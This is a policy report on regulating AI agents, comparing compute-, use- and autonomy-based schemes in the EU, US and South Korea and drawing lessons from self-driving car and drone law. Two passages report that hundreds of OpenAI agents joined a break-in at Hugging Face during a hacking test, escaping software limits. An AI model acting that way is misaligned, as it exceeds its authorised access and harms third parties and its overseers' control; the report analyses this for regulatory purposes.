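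The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer proposal, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its sponsors were Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft used the same 10^26 threshold but also required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. Large developers were those with more than $500 million, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as firms that the higher threshold would cover.

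A revenue test exempts start-ups and leaves the regulator with a handful of firms to watch, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that sells little. Under the June draft, a company with $40 million in revenue could have trained a model with 10^27 operations and had no duties under the frontier rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, partly fixes this by treating any entity that trains a model above 10^26 operations as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The large tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and the very large tier covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The company with $40 million in revenue would have to publish transparency reports, but it would not need a safety framework or an annual audit, however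 much it spent.

The two federal texts also differ in how they would be kept up to date. Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would recommend each year from 2028 whether to update the main definitions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would let a Commerce official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Its summary mentions no power to lower them, which the official would need in order to keep covering the strongest models if developers keep building stronger models with less compute.

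### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, regulates AI by both use and compute. AI counts as "high-impact" if it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, health care, nuclear power, transport, hiring and lending. The act also puts safety duties on systems whose training compute passes a threshold set by government decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. A self-driving taxi falls under the list, and the largest chat models may pass the threshold. As in Europe, there is no separate class for agents that work outside the listed fields.

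### The four examples under three schemes

The table assumes AlphaFold's training compute for the protein-structure predictor and Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's training compute, so a model at that level could be above or below each compute threshold.

| System | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Autonomy-generality tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Outside the Act if built only for scientific research, otherwise minimal | Not covered | 1 |
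| Self-driving car | High-risk, but vehicle approval law supplies the duties | Not covered | 1, or 2 if it drives as well as an expert |
| Chat model without tools, at GPT-4's level | Transparency duties; model presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered | 1 |
| Chat model without tools, at o3's level | Transparency duties; systemic risk if above 10^25 FLOP or designated | Covered if above 10^26 operations | 2, or 3 on Aguirre's wording |
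| General-purpose agent with a model at o3's level | Same as the chat model, until somebody puts it to a listed use | Same as the chat model | 3 |

The schemes differ least on the protein-structure predictor, where the only real question is whether to require an audit. They differ on GPT-4, which is above the EU's compute threshold, at a fifth of California's, and in Tier 1. Few people would call a model of that strength a systemic risk in 2026, so by that measure the EU threshold is already out of date, although a developer can contest the classification through the rebuttal procedure.

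Existing law puts the chat model and the agent in the same class because they have the same compute and neither has a listed purpose. Aguirre's wording usually puts them in the same class too, but one with the heaviest duties. Only the Future of Life Institute's count separates them.

### An agent doing unlisted work

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a general-purpose agent to increase sales. The agent decides to buy advertisements, change prices, order stock and write to former customers. Annex III lists none of these activities. Under EU law, customers who exchange messages with the agent should know that it is a machine, and the model's developer must provide its usual documentation and perhaps meet the systemic-risk duties. California's law would affect the developer only over catastrophic harm, if at all. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the developer would have needed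 an approved plan before training the model and government certification before selling it.

The AI Act's result makes sense if the danger lies in the task, because running a small shop rarely causes serious harm. Tier 3 makes sense if the danger lies in what the same agent might do when it goes wrong or when somebody gives it a worse goal. Reed and colleagues distinguish the user's "goal autonomy", the power to choose the aim, from the agent's "solution autonomy", the power to choose the means. A list of uses classifies the aim, but much of the new risk comes from means that the intended purpose doesn't mention.

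An agent can also drift into a listed use. If the shop owner asks it to find a part-time assistant, it may start ranking applicants, which is high-risk work under Annex III. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That rule suits a recruitment firm that deliberately sells the agent as a hiring tool, but it suits the shop owner badly, since they may not know that the agent ranked anybody. The agent's developer can avoid responsibility by forbidding such uses in its terms.

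METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and no customer was involved. A rule about intended use is hard to apply in such a case, and the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market. Laws like California's do apply inside the laboratory, because they require large developers to cover internal use in their risk frameworks, but only for models above the compute line.

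Conversely, the tiers miss some harms that the use list covers. A small statistical model that scores job applicants for a recruiter may be weak in all three properties, which puts it in Tier 0, with no duties. The AI Act treats it as high-risk, and it could mark down women or older people thousands of times a day. A legislature that replaced the use list with the tiers would drop the protections against this kind of harm, and Aguirre's concern with loss of control is no reason to drop them.

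### A small model that acts alone

The other hard case is a model that needed little compute but can act on its own. A developer might distill it from a larger model and let it run code and use websites from a laptop. American state law would not cover it, however autonomous it is, because its compute falls below the 10^26 threshold. Under EU law, if the model is general, its developer may have to provide documentation, and the Commission can designate it under Annex XIII. Designation requires capabilities or impact that match those of the most advanced models, so an agent that is only competent would not qualify.

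The tiers would place this model in Tier 2 if it is general and autonomous, and in Tier 3 if it also works at expert level. This makes sense if control depends on those properties, but it would be difficult to enforce. A regulator can find the few companies that run enormous data centers but cannot easily find everyone who adapts a small model. A requirement to seek approval before training would also cover university groups and hobbyists who might not know it applied to them. Limiting the training duties to large runs, and applying the release duties to anyone who offers a highly autonomous product commercially, would leave a gap but could be enforced.

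### Whether rules about use can cope with agents

The best argument for use-based rules is that some of them work without measuring autonomy. Data protection law requires certain results from whoever controls the processing of personal data, regardless of whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this defense because the authority was responsible for choosing to deploy the system and use its output.

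The same reasoning would cover an agent that leaks a customer's records. Trahan gave Hendrix another reason for rules about use. She defended leaving deployment and use to the states because those are the stages at which AI affects people's housing, jobs, health care and credit.

Reed and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that the basic tools of regulation still suit agents. But they find three problems that drafting use categories more carefully would not solve.

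The developer of a model knows how it tends to fail, but a different firm controls how it is used. A bank, for example, may never hear about those failures because suppliers treat the information as confidential, and the developer does not know how that bank will use the model. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to pass on some documentation, but it is generic by nature.

Results-based duties also weaken in practice. No internal control can prevent every failure, and regulators issue guidance and tend to go easier on firms that follow it. The authors think the effective standard ends up as something like due diligence, which is stricter than ordinary care but well short of an absolute duty. Good monitoring records are also evidence against the firm, which creates a disincentive like the one Ramakrishnan sees in liability.

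Some risks can't be attributed to any single user. If many firms run trading agents with similar models and training data, the agents may all sell at once without any agreement between the firms, even if each firm has complied with every rule about its own use.

A British case shows how a rule written for one kind of business can fail to cover the source of a harm. When illegal AI-generated images spread on the social network X, the communications regulator Ofcom could examine how the platform had handled the risk, but the Online Safety Act gave it no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created such images.

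The paper makes a good case that duties on users alone will not be enough, but it neither proposes autonomy tiers nor shows that they would do better. It recommends that regulators reach suppliers through contracts or direct supervision, monitor systems while they run, and judge an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would. It also argues that firms should restrict what an agent can do by technical means and not rely on reviewing its decisions afterwards. Most of these ideas assume that a regulator already oversees the activity. They would help a bank's customers more than those of the online shop, where data protection law applies but no specialist regulator supervises the business.

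Use-based rules also have a political weakness, because putting duties on every employer and lender creates more opponents than regulating five laboratories. Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on the developers and users of systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

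### Adding the tiers to the law in place

The EU could add much of the grading without a new statute, because the Act lets the Commission update the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by the legislature. The Commission could specify, for example, how long a task a model must complete unaided, and how reliably, before its autonomy counts toward designation. This would bring some models below 10^25 FLOP under the systemic-risk duties. It would not cover narrow autonomous systems such as cars, because Annex XIII deals only with general-purpose models, and it could not create a license or strict liability.

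American states face a different problem because Congress may override their laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate deployment and use. Aguirre's tiers regulate both development and deployment. Under the draft, a state could probably have kept duties on a company that sells an agent, but not Tier 3's requirement of approval before training.

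The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt state law more narrowly. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The second of these areas would cover the independent audits in Aguirre's Tier 2. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised summary in November under which more protective state laws would survive, though the full text was not yet public.

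The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, begins on January 3, 2027. A state drafter who cannot wait for the outcome would be safer attaching the tier duties to whoever deploys a highly autonomous product, since both federal texts leave room for state rules on deployment.

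## Learning from the rules for self-driving vehicles and drones

Road and airspace regulators have been writing rules for self-steering machines for more than a decade, so people drafting AI rules can see how several ways of tying duties to autonomy have worked. Vehicle laws mostly depend on whether a person or the machine is driving, while drone laws depend more on how much harm a particular flight could do.

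### The six levels of driving automation

Most vehicle laws take their scale of driving automation from SAE International, a professional association of engineers that first published it in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) explains the scale at length, and the 2021 edition keeps the same six levels. Each level divides three jobs between the person and the machine: moving the car, watching the road and reacting to it, and taking over when something goes wrong.

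| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited conditions |
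| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

At level 3 the person need not watch the road but must respond to the system's requests to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after each request. At level 4 nobody has to respond, so if a sensor fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, for example by switching on its hazard lights and pulling onto the shoulder. Emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment.

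Levels 1 to 4 each apply only within a feature's "operational design domain", SAE's term for the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed the feature. One of SAE's example features works only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore warns against reading the numbers as a ranking.

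SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and its document imposes no requirements. The maker assigns a level based on how it intends the feature to work, and SAE thinks no set of tests could confirm that level. A driver who falls asleep at level 3 still counts as the person ready to take over. A prototype that its maker intends for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A legislature that writes "level 3" into a statute therefore gives legal force to the maker's stated intentions. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness where it relies on a system's "intended purpose".

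### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver in the seat, for testing without one, and for deployment, which includes selling the cars or charging for rides. The state adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. Makers of cars must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase, and makers of heavy trucks must complete 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also prepare a safety case.

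California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover, among other things, component failures, whether the system drives safely when nothing has failed, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The department may consult outside experts when it reviews the case. The manufacturer must also declare the conditions in which its vehicles will operate and certify that it designed them to be incapable of driving themselves outside those conditions. To change the conditions, a permit holder needs an updated safety case and, for cars, at least 25,000 more test miles.

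The mileage requirement is weaker evidence than it looks. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. If a car's death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A maker would therefore have to test its car for about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The required 50,000 miles are about one five-thousandth of that. Driving that far can show that a car handles common situations, but the safety case has to cover the rare ones.

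After deployment, the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather in which it operates. A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so since July 1, 2026 police have been able to send the maker a notice of noncompliance, to which it must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Robotaxi companies also face separate rules from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

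### The suspension of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is a standard way for a level 4 system to make itself safe after a failure, but here it made her injuries worse.

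On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits indefinitely, effective immediately. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the department acted because it had safety concerns and Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision. *California orders Cruise off the road* (Cole, 2023) quotes the department's finding that the cars "are not safe for the public's operation". Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

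Separate permits let the regulator move Cruise back a stage without closing the company. The effect was still severe. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case also shows that a permit system depends heavily on the company's own account of an accident, so a false or incomplete account needs to be grounds for suspension in itself.

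### Britain and Germany

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from the person in the driver's seat to a company. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorize it, and an "authorised self-driving entity" must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offenses such as dangerous driving for what the car does while driving itself. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over if the car gives a proper warning. A service without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator.

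To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues describe part of the scheme as effectively a driving test for vehicles. The act also makes it a crime to market a driver-assistance feature in a way that leads people to think the car can drive itself. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes and can then recover the money from the maker.

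In June 2025 the government planned to allow small driverless taxi pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, there is no record yet of accidents under the transfer of responsibility.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed a driver using a level 3 system to look away from the road, but the driver must take over when the system signals or when something is obviously wrong. The law still treats that person as the driver. Since 2021, the Act has also allowed level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in areas that the authorities have approved. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to shut it down or clear a maneuver remotely.

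German law already made a vehicle's registered keeper strictly liable for the injuries it causes, whoever is driving. The legislature kept that rule and doubled the liability cap for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the keeper's insurer without proving whether the person or the software was in control. This is a useful precedent for AI rules, because if whoever runs an agent were strictly liable, victims would not have to argue about how autonomous it was.

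### Drones

European drone rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, sort flights into three categories. The "open" category covers drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight, below 120 meters and away from crowds. These flights need no prior permission. Most other flights fall into the "specific" category, in which the operator must get authorization from the national aviation authority or, for some standard flights, file a declaration. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers, and requires certificates for the aircraft and its operator, as in ordinary aviation.

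For the specific category, operators usually follow a method called SORA. They score the risk to people on the ground, mainly from the drone's size and how many people live below its route, and then the risk of hitting another aircraft. The two scores determine which of six assurance levels applies, and higher levels require stronger evidence about matters such as maintenance and crew training.

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, in force since 2016, covers drones under 55 pounds that a certified pilot flies within sight. Flying beyond the pilot's sight has usually required an individual waiver. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, which would replace those waivers with permits for smaller operations and certificates for larger ones. Limits on flights would depend partly on population density. The company operating the drone would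 be responsible for the flight, and the manufacturer would declare that the aircraft meets accepted standards.

The same five-kilogram drone can face very different duties:

| Flight | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Filming an empty field within sight | Open: no prior permission | Part 107: a certified pilot |
| Inspecting a power line beyond sight | Specific: authorization or declaration | A waiver, or a permit or certificate under Part 108 as proposed |
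| Carrying goods that could seriously harm bystanders in a crash | Certified | Forbidden under Part 107 |

The European scheme also takes autonomy into account. A drone whose pilot cannot intervene may not fly in the open category, however small it is, but a drone that follows a preset route may fly in any category if its pilot can still take control.

### Makers who stayed at level 2

Most of the vehicle duties described above begin at level 3. At level 2 the person is legally the driver, however well the system steers. So a maker that claims a higher level gains little, has to get permits and file reports, and may take on blame.

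In December 2016, Uber began testing cars in San Francisco without a permit, claiming that they did not count as autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, while the person meant to monitor it was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged that person but found no basis for charging the company.

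Uber's argument would fail in California today. The state's testing rules cover any vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at levels 3 to 5, and the California DMV counts a test vehicle as autonomous even if a person on board monitors it. The rules cite the April 2021 edition of the SAE levels. If they cited no date, a private committee could change the scope of the law by revising the levels, and ISO already lists its joint version with SAE for revision.

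A company can still avoid the rules by describing the goal of its product as level 2. Tesla told the DMV in late 2020 that its system for driving on city streets was a level 2 feature, though it sold the package as "Full Self-Driving". SAE recommends against the term "self-driving" because people use it for systems with very different abilities. Tesla's product has since become much more capable, and the company has added "Supervised" to the name, which keeps the customer legally responsible for watching the road.

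A company that labels its system level 2 instead of level 3 may be evading heavier duties or being cautious. A system that drives well for hours and then makes a serious mistake does need a supervisor, and labeling it level 3 would be dishonest. Mercedes-Benz won German approval in December 2021 for a level 3 system that worked on motorways at up to 60 kilometers per hour. That system triggered heavier duties than a Tesla system that could be used on far more roads and at far higher speeds, because the levels depend on how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not on how much danger the car can encounter. Supervising also becomes harder as the system improves, since people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars to add warnings, after the federal safety regulator found that Autopilot's checks on drivers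 might not prevent misuse.

A lawsuit over a crash in Florida tested whether the level 2 label protects a maker in court. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee drove a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defense side, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

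Tesla asked the judge to throw out the $243 million verdict, arguing that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025). The judge refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief opposing what it calls a duty to adopt non-standard features in cars. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the punitive damages award, stresses that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

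Florida legislators had considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March, according to Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla. The site also reports that federal regulators had widened an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance to 3.2 million vehicles. In Electrek's view, the verdict mattered mainly because jurors saw internal evidence and could weigh how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

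The verdict suggests that a maker can be held liable for a product just below a regulatory threshold, because a jury does not have to accept the maker's stated division of work between driver and car. But it is one case, and an appeal could eliminate most of the damages. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and the driver-assistance rules let Tesla keep selling the feature during that time.

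### Which lessons carry over

Reed and colleagues think it is hard to draw general conclusions from self-driving vehicles, because regulators test and certify that technology for a single activity. This objection applies most strongly to the tests. A regulator can compare a car with a careful human driver over a number of miles. But one AI agent may both write code and negotiate with suppliers, and a regulator could learn almost nothing from 50,000 successful hotel bookings about how the agent would handle a company's payroll.

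Operating conditions are also much harder to set for a general agent, which has none by default. A developer could declare which websites the agent may visit, which accounts it may use, how much it may spend and how long it may run, and software outside the model could enforce these limits. For the online shop's agent, they would be comparable to the boundary around a robotaxi's service area. But they would restrict a general agent less than a service area restricts a car, because an agent with access to a single email account can still hire people, make contracts or threaten someone.

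Limits on software may also fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. A robotaxi company can certify that its cars will not drive themselves outside a mapped area, and a regulator can check. Few developers could honestly certify the equivalent for a general agent with a browser. A statute could therefore treat an agent without declared and enforced limits as the equivalent of level 5, with the heaviest duties, and reduce the duties for a developer that shows its limits hold.

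Drone rules are a better model for the duties of deployers, because the same agent can do harmless and dangerous jobs. A firm might need no permission to let an agent draft replies to customers, but need authorization before letting it move their money. A drone operator who decides to fly beyond sight can apply first, whereas an agent may change the operation in the middle of a job, as when the shop's agent starts ranking applicants. Drone-style rules would therefore have to require the software to stop at the boundary until somebody with authority lets it continue. The European ban on open-category flights that a pilot cannot interrupt is easier to copy. No agent should qualify for the lightest duties unless a person can stop it at any time.

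That condition does little if nobody is paying attention. McGee, for example, could have braked before the intersection. The line between consultant and approver on the five-role scale for AI agents has the same weakness as the line between levels 2 and 3. California's testing definition partly fixes this because it covers what the maker has built or is trying to build. Under a similar rule, an agent that could finish the work unaided would count as autonomous even if it showed the customer an "approve" button.

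This would also burden developers whose approval steps work. A drafter could let them earn lighter duties with evidence, for instance by planting harmful steps in the agent's plans and counting how many the approvers reject. That is a better measure than the number of approvals, which could be just as high if people approved plans without reading them.

The British division of responsibility would suit agents fairly well. The shop owner would answer for the goal, such as an instruction to deceive customers, and an authorized company would answer for the means the agent chose. With a car, the maker is an obvious candidate for that role. But an agent may combine one firm's model with another's tools and a third's interface, so the statute would have to specify which firm needs authorization. Otherwise each could blame another's component for the choice of means.

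In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) proposes giving each kind of task its own legal aim instead of regulating all AI under a single scheme: safety for autonomous systems such as vehicles, and fairness and explainability for systems that allocate things such as jobs or loans. The experience with vehicles and drones supports this approach, since their regulators succeeded where they knew the activity well. The approach is harder to apply to general agents, because one job can involve several kinds of task, and nobody may know which ones until the agent has started.

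Park also cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required at least three people to accompany a vehicle, one of them carrying a red flag, and set a speed limit of four miles per hour. Cars later became safe enough to drive without the flag, and the law had to change. A rule that requires human approval of every action could become just as outdated if agents prove more reliable than the people who supervise them, so drafters should state what evidence would justify relaxing it.

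The DMV could move Cruise back to testing with drivers because Cruise ran all its cars. A regulator could do much the same with an agent that runs on its developer's servers, by requiring a human to approve each step until the developer fixes a fault. But it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

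## Writing safe harbors for narrow, passive and weak tools

Aguirre would let a developer return to ordinary liability by showing that its system belongs to a safer kind, and he lists five grounds for doing so.

| Ground | Test | What the developer submits |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute | Training and operation both stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps | Credible estimates of training compute and maximum operating speed |
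| Weak | Roughly, below human experts at the tasks it is intended for | Safety case |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited range of tasks, for which the developer specifically designed and trained it | Safety case |
| Passive | Very limited ability, "even under modest modification", to act or do complex many-step tasks without direct human control | Safety case |
| Safe, secure and controllable | Provably safe, or a risk analysis shows negligible expected harm | Safety case |

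A government agency, or an auditor it has credentialed, has to approve each safety case. A compute claim needs only compute estimates, which large developers would already have. Aguirre would separately require these developers to report any model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation, at first with good-faith quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof.

The test of "negligible expected harm" needs a numerical threshold. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-100-million yearly chance of killing 100,000 both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year. A legislature may want to treat these two risks differently, and could do so by setting a separate limit on worst-case harm.

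### The compute ground

Ceilings at one-tenth of the caps would be 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for operation, or the output of about 10,000 H100 chips. AlphaFold and GPT-4 would both fall well under the training ceiling.

This ground for safe harbor is too generous for 2026. If Sam McCandlish is right that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a developer could exempt a highly autonomous, general and capable agent from strict liability with just two estimates. The speed ceiling would block some of these claims, because a popular service runs on a very large cluster, but a developer could avoid the ceiling by selling the model for customers to run on their own machines.

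Aguirre asks for a threshold "at least" ten times lower, so a legislature could choose 10^25 FLOP, which matches his reporting threshold and excludes GPT-4 from the safe harbor. That threshold would also become less effective as training grows more efficient. It would be safer to let low compute shorten the procedure but not qualify a system by itself. A small developer could then file its compute estimates with a signed statement that its system is narrow, passive or weak, and skip the safety case unless somebody challenged the statement.

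### Who has to prove what

Aguirre's regime leaves the burden of proof unclear. His strict liability applies only to systems with all three properties, so the maker of a chess program would face ordinary liability even if it never claimed a safe harbor. Yet he writes that uncontrollable AGI should count as abnormally dangerous "in the absence of a safety case", and that the burden of proof should fall on developers.

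If the injured person must prove that a system was strong in all three properties, the safe harbor does little more than give developers certainty in advance. That proof would be hard to assemble because the developer holds the test results. If the law instead presumes that every AI system is dangerous, the maker of a spam filter needs an official ruling before selling it.

A workable rule lies between these. The injured person would show that the developer sold or promoted the product as a general assistant or an agent, and the developer would then have to prove one of the grounds for safe harbor. A developer could do this at trial without having filed a claim, but one with prior approval would not have to argue the point again. Aguirre leaves the treatment of unclaimed safe harbors to standards that groups of companies would write with nonprofits and government agencies. Companies have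 an interest in the answer, so the legislature should settle the question in the statute.

### Whether one missing property is enough

Aguirre joins the grounds for the safe harbor with "and/or", so a system can qualify by being narrow, passive or weak. He adds that the safe harbor should be easier to claim for systems that meet two of these grounds. His examples of systems that meet one are a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, a self-driving car, and a capable general system that can barely act on its own.

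A safe harbor that required a product to lack two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and strength) would exclude more of the dangerous products. But it would also remove the reason to sell a passive version of a strong general model, because that version lacks only autonomy. A drafter who wants to influence design therefore has to accept products that lack only one.

Weakness is the least reliable of the three properties. A personal assistant can go from below expert level to above it when its maker swaps in a new model, with no visible change to the product. The test also depends on the tasks a system is "intended" for, so a developer could claim to intend its assistant for work it does badly. Weak agents also make more mistakes, and one with access to a customer's bank account can empty it by mistake. The argument for treating weak agents lightly is that people can probably stop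 them, so the safety case for one should show that its owner can interrupt it and reverse what it does.

### Exemptions for what a system is

Two existing exemptions depend on the nature of the product. Both exempt it from regulatory duties and leave the maker open to lawsuits.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system with a purpose listed in Annex III from the high-risk class when it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. A program that converts job applications to a common format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants could not, partly because a system that profiles people always stays high-risk.

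The maker itself assesses whether its system qualifies for the safe harbor. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it must document that assessment before the product goes on sale, register the system, and give the assessment to authorities on request. Authorities can fine a maker that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Self-assessment is much cheaper than the prior approval Aguirre proposes, but errors are found only if somebody checks.

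The American exemption for clinical decision software dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that meets four conditions is not a medical device, so its maker does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

- it does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment
- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
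- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

The fourth condition is stricter than Aguirre's definition of "passive", which requires a person to be in control but not to understand the advice. A chat model that tells a doctor to change a dose without showing which records or studies support the change is passive but would fail the American test. Adding this condition would partly address the worry that people approve actions without thinking, though software can give bad reasons persuasively.

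Both laws look mainly at what the maker intends the product to do. Aguirre's definition of "passive" is stricter, because it covers what the system could do after a modest change. His definitions of "weak" and "narrow" omit that condition, but a statute should apply it to all three. The statute should also use the same wording as the tiers, which depend on whether a system "can easily be made to" act alone. Otherwise a model could be autonomous under one part of the law and passive under another.

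Neither phrase has a measurable definition. A statute could define a modest change as one that a competent programmer can make in a week with publicly available software. A chat model at o3's level would probably not qualify for the safe harbor, since a programmer could connect it to a browser in less than a week.

### Protection for what a developer does

Other laws and bills protect developers based on their conduct, whatever they build. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil suits over errors its product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

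In return, the developer would have to publish two documents and keep them up to date. One is a "model card", which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The other is the "model specification", which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason each time. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures.

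This protection goes further than Aguirre's because it would also remove liability for negligence, leaving only liability for recklessness or willful misconduct. A client harmed by a false legal citation could still sue the lawyer, but might recover from no one if the lawyer had used the tool with reasonable care. The bill also makes no distinction based on autonomy, so an agent that drafts and files documents could qualify as easily as a search tool. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), listed no cosponsors and no action after introduction.

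Texas has had a related defense in force since January 1, 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids, among other things, building AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through means such as testing, feedback from others, or following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI.

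In Texas, following a framework is a defense only if the company also found the violation. This gives companies a reason to look for violations, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. But the clause does not require a company to fix what it finds. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Only the state can sue under the act, so the defense protects against civil penalties but does not affect an injured person's negligence claim.

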